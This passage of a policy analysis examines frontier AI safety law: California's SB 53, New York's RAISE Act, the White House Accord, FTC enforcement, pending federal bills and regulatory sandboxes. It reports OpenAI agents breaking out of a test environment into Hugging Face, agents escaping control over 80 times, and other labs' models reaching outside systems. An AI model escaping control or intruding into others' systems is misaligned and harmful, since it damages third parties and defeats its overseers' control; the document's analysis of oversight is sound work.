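
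AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only *large* frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a safety framework.

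The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that harmed thousands of people one at a time would fall outside this definition.

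A developer has to describe its approach to ten subjects:

- using outside standards and best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards
- reviewing the results before release or extensive internal use
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- responding to incidents
- governing the process within the company
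- managing risks from its own internal use of its models

The statute sets no minimum for any of these. For example, a developer must explain how it uses third parties, but the law doesn't specify how long those parties should have with a model or what access they need.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

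Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

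The Hugging Face break-in may not meet this definition. No injuries were reported, so the state might have to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than simply found a way out of a badly sealed test environment. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and reported one expert's view that stricter rules might also help the company by creating an obstacle for competitors.

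The whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a skipped test doesn't get these protections, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

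Enforcement depends heavily on these employees because legislators removed third-party audits from the bill shortly before it passed. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* observed that, without audits, catching violations would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but seems to face no fine under it.

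### What New York changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

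The amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's. For example, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original act covered models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, while the final version uses California's test instead. The two laws also have the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, and the same ten subjects for the framework. The amended text published by the New York State Senate shows the remaining differences.

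| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer approaches ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
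| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Broad |
| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement every two years and a share of the office's costs |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No section on it |

The most important difference is probably that New York's new office can write rules. It could define what "in detail" means, for instance by requiring each framework to state how long outside testers will have with a model. That would come close to setting a minimum standard, although developers might argue in court that the rule went beyond the act. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the Department of Financial Services has already enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade.

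New York's reporting deadline is also harder to delay. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait to finish a long internal investigation. The higher fine for repeat violations makes less difference, because it is still tiny compared with what a developer could gain from an early release.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

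A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's law less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, which had graded companies on their Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

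OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, but called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, so it considered the safeguards unnecessary.

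The outcome depends on which reading is correct. On the Midas Project's reading, the only question is whether the model reached the high category, and OpenAI had already said that it did. OpenAI's reading also requires long-range autonomy, which is much harder for an outsider to check. The company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertised that the new model could take on "long-running tasks", but it also described users steering the model as it worked, which is not quite independence.

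Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even if they were, OpenAI wrote the clause and could have clarified it before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks.

The vague wording makes it harder to prove that OpenAI failed to follow its framework. It also makes it harder to prove that the company misled the public by claiming to have followed it, because SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI would have had neither defence if it had committed in the framework to releasing no model in the high category without certain named safeguards.

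The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't comment, even to confirm or deny an investigation. It had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026, so no court has decided which reading is right.

### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. News reports of the suit don't mention a claim under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that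 every major AI lab had identified.

The older laws look weaker than SB 53 if one compares only the fines. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while the limit under SB 53 is $1 million. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these cases as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000.

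But the state is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a fine. An order to run tests more safely would probably affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

The case may also give safety promises legal force that SB 53 doesn't. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. If he wins on that point, a developer could be liable for reassuring statements that aren't in its framework. No court has ruled on any of the claims yet.

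### The incentive to promise less

Suppose one developer promises eight weeks of outside testing and provides six, while another promises "appropriate" outside testing and provides two. The first has broken its framework and risks a fine, but the second has probably complied, although it tested far less. The first developer therefore has good reason to promise only "appropriate" testing in the next version of its framework.

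A maximum fine of $1 million gives developers a fairly small incentive to make their promises vague. A developer might reasonably risk the fine to earn the trust of customers and staff with a specific promise. If legislators raised the maximum to 3% of turnover, as in the EU, developers would have much stronger reasons both to keep their promises and to make them vague. Higher fines therefore make more sense once the law sets minimum content for a framework.

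There is little evidence so far on whether developers have responded in this way. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory, but the new condition about its lead over competitors suggests that competition was at least as important. Zhu found that most changes to frameworks weakened a commitment, but that count can't show why companies made them. OpenAI's narrow reading of its own clause may be the closest example, since it appeared just after breaking a framework became illegal. OpenAI says it was only clarifying its original meaning.

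A better test would compare the promises of developers above California's revenue threshold with those of similar developers below it, before and after January 2026. Even that test would give weak evidence, because few companies train frontier models.

Developers can also put ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't treat as their framework. If only Anthropic's separate compliance framework counts under SB 53, for example, the company could depart from its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching its duty to follow its framework. It still couldn't make misleading statements in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

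California gives developers 30 days to publish a revised framework, which leaves another gap. A developer could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. Anyone who checked the website on the day of the release would see the old framework, and the statute doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

### What the laws can still achieve

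The required subjects limit how much a developer can weaken its framework. It can write a weak passage on internal use, but it can't omit the subject. New York raises this minimum a little by requiring detail, and its regulator could raise it further. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, still considers California's minimum very low because a company can adopt a voluntary plan of its choice and change it as needed.

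Publishing the frameworks lets people outside government check whether developers follow them. The Midas Project had no power to inspect OpenAI, but anyone could compare the framework with OpenAI's account of the model, so the group's allegation was in the press five days after the release. Competitors, customers and journalists can make the same comparison. Transformer also suggested that published policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits. A developer with much weaker promises than its rivals might then have trouble defending itself after an accident.

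The approach also suits a government with few experts, because an attorney general doesn't have to work out how much testing is enough, only whether the company did what it wrote. Checking this is much harder when the promise depends on a technical judgement, as the dispute over long-range autonomy shows, because the state needs the expertise it was trying to do without.

These laws are probably better at stopping a company from quietly abandoning good practices than at getting a careless company to adopt them. California's legislators may later require more. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that audit requirements could return under the next governor.

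### Whether the laws will last

These laws may not survive federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine named the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. Trump later called for federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development.

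An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress has already rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. But the threat of federal preemption can weaken a law that remains in force. If a developer expects a 40% chance that SB 53 will be overridden before a case ends, the expected fine falls by 40%. Because the fine was already small, the larger effect may be that companies delay hiring compliance staff and officials avoid a test case that could invite a federal challenge.

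The threat to these state laws may have eased since the summer of 2026. A bipartisan group of attorneys general has urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Republicans have also lost both chambers of Congress, so Congress is less likely to override state laws without setting federal duties. It could instead adopt similar duties for the whole country. Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard.

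SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that compulsory disclosure violates its First Amendment right to free speech. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and SpaceXAI took the case to a federal appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that a broad ruling in the company's favour could also undermine SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Such a ruling would hurt these two laws more than it would hurt a rule requiring specific safety tests, because they depend on published frameworks to show what each developer has to do.

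## The White House Accord of September 2026

While California and New York were passing laws, the federal government asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to let officials examine their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer helps the government choose. The original plan was for 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness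 and then shortened the period. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Refusing may still have seemed risky. Ten days after the signing, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of cybersecurity concerns, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the controls forced Anthropic to remove the models from public access. In August the White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews but kept it secret (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company has done what it agreed to do.

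That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached outside systems. All three companies signed the accord that followed.

### Four layers on one page

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text.

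Each company promises four layers of controls. First, internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

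The accord covers training, which is a strength because it is disputed whether the EU's AI Act applies when a model escapes during testing. The board committee and internal team resemble the oversight and assurance roles in the European code of practice. Four of the six companies had already accepted that code's safety chapter, so the accord probably adds little to what they had agreed to do. It may matter more for Meta, which had refused to accept the chapter.

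Microsoft and Amazon made the White House pledges of 2023, but neither signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord leaves the hardest decisions to the companies. National Law Review points out that it does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, how auditors should test the controls, or what the board must do if the auditors find a serious problem. Companies do not have to publish the results. The accord also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

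The audit is also narrow, because it only has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a developer decided to review one in every thousand records of what its agents do, it would pass the audit by reviewing that many, even though it would miss most break-ins. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

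ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" when asked whether it was binding, while House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary. In practice, Trump's phrase means that a company that breaks the accord faces criticism but no penalty under it.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI. CNA (2026) reported the deadlines the White House announced.

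| What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make violations of the accord easier to see. Before the meeting, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one, but from January it will have missed a deadline. The White House also knows which companies to ask about compliance.

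A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The company may also hire the auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit. If the board committee meets in January, it will probably review plans and appointments, because there will have been little time to test anything.

The public can check even less, because companies have agreed to announce only their processes for internal controls. A company could hire an auditor, receive a damning report and disclose neither the audit nor its findings without breaking any of the December commitments.

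The White House announced no consequence for missing a deadline. Companies that missed the Seoul deadline seem to have felt little pressure, though six large companies that deal directly with the president may feel more. That pressure depends on whether he continues to care about the accord.

Tightening the standards later could also be difficult. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop them, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it not to agree with rivals on, for example, a minimum testing period before release.

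### Punishing a false promise

Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing to a federal sanction. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, even in industries with no specific regulation. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. BBB National Programs notes that the FTC has already used this power against companies that made unsupported claims about AI products, including DoNotPay and Air AI.

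Suppose a developer tells customers that an independent auditor has tested all its safety controls, when the auditor has tested only two of the ten. The FTC could demand the auditor's contract and report, compare them with the claim, and bring a case. The developer might argue that it made its promise to the White House rather than to customers. But the accord presents the four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would help the FTC argue that they were meant to rely on the promise.

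The FTC's power to demand documents is important because outsiders can't see most breaches of the accord. If companies expect the FTC to use this power, they have a reason to keep their public claims accurate.

However, deception law punishes misleading claims rather than inadequate safety. A developer that says only that it has "engaged an auditor" may be telling the truth even if the audit is superficial. A developer that makes no claims about safety gives the FTC even less basis for a case. Like the state laws, this gives developers an incentive to promise less. The penalty for a first offence may also be mild, since the FTC usually begins with an order to stop and can seek fines if the company violates it.

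The FTC can also pursue unfair practices that harm consumers, even if the company made no false statement. But a break-in at another company might not fit that power well, particularly if no consumer lost money or data.

The FTC is investigating AI companies in an inquiry that began before the accord. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, citing a person with knowledge of the inquiry, reports that the first steps came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The inquiry covers unfair and deceptive practices and will probably consider harm from AI systems that escape control.

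In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency also asked for some marketing materials, which it would need for a deception case. The FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

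The FTC is not fully independent as an enforcer. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting where the companies signed the accord, and he helps lead the administration's AI task force. He has largely aligned the agency with Trump's priorities, though it has pursued cases against Meta and Amazon. State attorneys general can also bring cases, so a company can't rely on a friendly federal agency to avoid a deception claim. Eight sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October, a month before California's lawsuit.

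### The administration's case for self-policing

Vice President JD Vance said on the day of the signing that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The main reason appears in the June order, which credits America's lead in AI partly to the government's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Officials also cite the race with China. Trump argues that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies can already punish companies that cause harm.

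This argument works best for harms that someone notices and a court can remedy. It is weaker for the dangers the accord lists. A prosecution after a model has helped someone make a biological weapon would come too late, and even a large damages award might not cover the harm.

Existing law may also have trouble assigning blame. Ferguson has compared AI to a tool that does what someone tells it, which makes the person or company behind it responsible. That is reasonable when a criminal asks a model to attack a bank. But nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI tested them carelessly, without a specific safety duty to apply.

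Ferguson also argues that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The concern is economically sound, because many compliance costs are not proportional to a company's size. If an annual audit cost $10 million, it would take 0.05% of a developer's revenue if it earned $20 billion a year, but 5% if it earned $200 million. The larger company could easily afford such a rule and might welcome it because a smaller rival could not.

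Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies from audits, as California does for safety frameworks, but a small company could still train a dangerous model. Lawmakers could instead require audits for every frontier developer and subsidise them for the smaller ones, which would keep the safety benefit but cost public money.

Voluntary arrangements can protect incumbents too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that large developers attended the August meeting on the secret review framework, and that smaller AI labs were unhappy about being kept uninformed. The accord likewise lets six companies work out standards together. If customers or government agencies later demand that every developer meet those standards, the six will have shaped a requirement for rivals who had no say in it. A published law with a public consultation would at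 least let the smaller companies object.

Trump has made a different argument against the developers who want regulation, asking on Truth Social when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. This is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's warning, since the same rule can hardly both ruin the leading companies and protect them. Either could be true of a particular rule, which is a reason to examine its costs and who would bear them rather than reject regulation altogether.

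### What Congress could require instead

Some of the companies have asked for more than the accord. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, proposes a federal system for governing frontier AI. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that one part of the proposal, "reverse federalism", would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three weeks later it signed the accord, which says only that such steps may make sense as law "over time".

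The most detailed House proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes their first draft, which would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and have independent organisations audit them. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI models for three years.

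They introduced the Frontier Act in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the act would make audits and assessments mandatory, with requirements that depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new official in the Commerce Department could license the auditors. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

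The Frontier Act would therefore keep the accord's basic method while filling two of its largest gaps. The government would decide who is qualified to audit, and a company could not ignore a serious finding. Officials might still find it hard to use the power to suspend development, because they would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. They might be unable to show this for a developer that had poor controls but no obvious emergency.

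Senate negotiators have discussed a broader duty of care. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The proposal would shift the burden of explanation to developers, much like the harsh default rules that Ayres and Braithwaite propose. Negotiators also considered letting the government block unsafe models and letting companies challenge those decisions in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws.

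That last provision is a serious drawback if the federal duty turns out to be weak. A coalition asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states add to it, in a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also wanted the government, rather than companies, to set the safety standards, and it wanted independent audits to be mandatory.

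Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a bill with daily penalties. These add up for as long as a breach continues, so they can eventually exceed what a developer gains by delaying. California's $1 million fine is probably too small to do that. On the day the companies signed the accord, opponents in Congress blocked another bill that would have made reviews mandatory.

The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for such bills, but perhaps not by much. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will control the committees in both chambers and decide which bills reach a vote. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can still veto any bill that passes, and in September he suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require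 many Republican votes.

The accord could make those votes harder to win. As in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, modest early improvements can weaken the push for a law. If all six companies have hired auditors and held board meetings by the end of January, opponents of a bill can argue that self-policing is working, even if no auditor has tested any controls yet.

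## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm gets some relief from existing rules in return for testing its product under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, announced the first sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since followed. The White House Accord asks companies to accept new checks but offers them no relief from existing rules.

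### How a trial works

*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) divides the FCA's process into application, selection, testing and exit. Suppose a start-up has an app that automatically moves customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. Its application includes a plan for testing the app, with criteria for success and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong. The FCA then decides whether the app is a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, and whether the firm needs its help.

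If the FCA accepts the firm, it assigns a case officer, who helps design the test and complete the paperwork for a restricted authorisation. The firm can then offer the app to a limited number of customers while reporting regularly to the FCA. After six months, it submits a final report on the results and its next steps, and leaves the sandbox. Many firms then apply for permanent authorisation.

The firm can sell its product on a small scale before it has full permission, and it gets advice it might otherwise have to buy from consultants. The regulator sees a new product and its risks before it reaches the mass market.

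These two benefits can conflict. A quick trial that ends in authorisation is best for the firm, but the regulator may learn more from a trial that exposes a serious fault and ends the product. If all ten firms in a sandbox launched their products, the scheme would look like a success for business, but the regulator might have learned little, perhaps because it had admitted only products it already understood.

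### The evidence from British finance

Cornelli and colleagues studied whether the FCA's sandbox helped financial technology firms raise money between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups by then. The main analysis covered 56 of them, excluding firms that were large or belonged to large companies, such as HSBC.

The first comparison was between firms that had entered the sandbox and firms that would enter later. Entry increased the capital a firm raised over the next two years by about 15%, or $700,000. It also increased the firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter by about half, or about 3 percentage points from an average of 6%.

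A second comparison matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. The result was almost the same, at 15.1%. This comparison can't rule out that the FCA chose better firms, because two companies of the same age in the same city may have very different products. The first comparison handles that problem better, since the FCA eventually accepted every firm in it. But firms may have applied when they were about to look for investors, which would make the sandbox seem more useful than it was.

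The 15% figure is less exact than it looks. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the percentage depend partly on the unit of currency. They report that they also found a positive effect using other methods. The increase in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret.

Investors seem to have treated admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality. Small and young firms, which are hard for investors to judge, gained the most, and more of the money came from abroad and from first-time investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officers' advice also helped. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive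 and took out more patents.

The funding results are good evidence that the sandbox helped firms, but not that their products were safe. Investors can make money from a product that harms its customers, and a stamp of approval can make such a product easier to finance. In 2020 the researchers considered it too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability. Measuring them would require comparing complaints and losses from sandbox products with those from similar products outside the sandbox. Finding out what the FCA learned would require different evidence, such as which rules it changed after a trial and which dangers it caught.

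### The schemes for AI

Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. If the company follows the plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance, it can't be fined for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to others.

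Member states originally had until August 2026 to set up a sandbox. The 2026 amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Uuk reports that some countries have already begun and that their officials compared experiences at the AI Board's November meeting. The AI Office may now also run a sandbox for the whole Union, with priority for small and medium-sized firms, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

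Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets individual companies sign mitigation agreements with the state's AI office. Each agreement limits the company's AI trial, for instance by number of users or area, and lists the safeguards. In return, the state can lower its fines or give the company time to fix a breach before imposing a penalty.

Britain's AI Growth Lab has so far offered companies advice about rules rather than exemptions from them. The government originally proposed modifying rules temporarily, with planning, clinical care and robotics as the main examples. It also asked how it could make successful changes permanent (techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*). Waiving rules would need new legislation, and a minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the government intended to introduce it (Westminster Brief's *AI growth lab*).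 The version announced in June helps companies understand the existing rules, starting with legal services (UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*).

The SANDBOX Act, which US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would offer the most generous relief, but it has not become law. It would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of almost any federal agency's regulations. A waiver would last up to two years, and a company could renew it four times, for a total of up to ten years (Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office, which would have the final say.

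The waivers would not cover federal statutes, state laws or consumers' existing rights to sue. Participants would have to tell the public that they were in the sandbox and notify regulators within 72 hours if harm occurred, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

Supporters reasonably argue that some old rules don't suit AI. Kraus mentions transport regulations that assume a human operator, which could hold back self-driving vehicles even if they were safer. He adds that such vehicles arguably need new standards rather than none. Each year the White House office would recommend rules for Congress to change or repeal, but the bill doesn't favour changing a rule over repealing it.

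Cruz's committee postponed its work on AI bills in July 2026 because senators couldn't agree on a package, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Cruz will lose control of the committee in January, when unpassed bills lapse, so the SANDBOX Act's prospects look poor.

### What a waiver can buy

A waiver gives a regulator something to bargain with. Suppose the law requires six months of outside testing before a developer can release a model, and each month of delay costs the developer $30 million. The regulator offers to cut the period to two months if the developer gives officials access to its models and test records, which would cost the developer $50 million. The developer saves $120 million by releasing four months earlier, so it is $70 million better off after paying for the access. The regulator gets information that the original rule would not have provided.

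This bargain needs a strict rule to begin with, which works in the same way as Ayres and Braithwaite's harsh default. Without a binding rule on testing, the regulator in this example would have nothing to trade. A government that sets up a sandbox instead of writing rules therefore gives up much of what would make a developer cooperate.

The regulator must also be able to refuse an application. Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency could demand better safeguards before granting a waiver, but the company could reject them and appeal to the White House. A company that expected to win on appeal would have little reason to offer the agency concessions.

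Relief from fines during a sandbox trial, as in the EU, can persuade a company to show officials failures that it would have a reason to hide if it expected a penalty for each one. However, the protection should cover only what happens in the trial, so that a company cannot enter a sandbox to escape the penalty for a breach it already knew about.

### Favouritism and capture

A sandbox can also be unfair. If admission brings a firm 15% more capital, a rival that the FCA turns away is at a disadvantage, even if its product is just as good. Cornelli and colleagues cite a Financial Times article that made this objection. They also cite Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who worried that regulators would become gatekeepers and slow innovation.

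The study does not show that rivals lost funding. Cornelli and colleagues argue that the sandbox firms were too small to use up the capital available to others, since British venture capital investment was about £3.8 billion in 2016. That makes a general shortage unlikely, but an investor choosing between two savings apps might still have picked the one with the FCA's approval.

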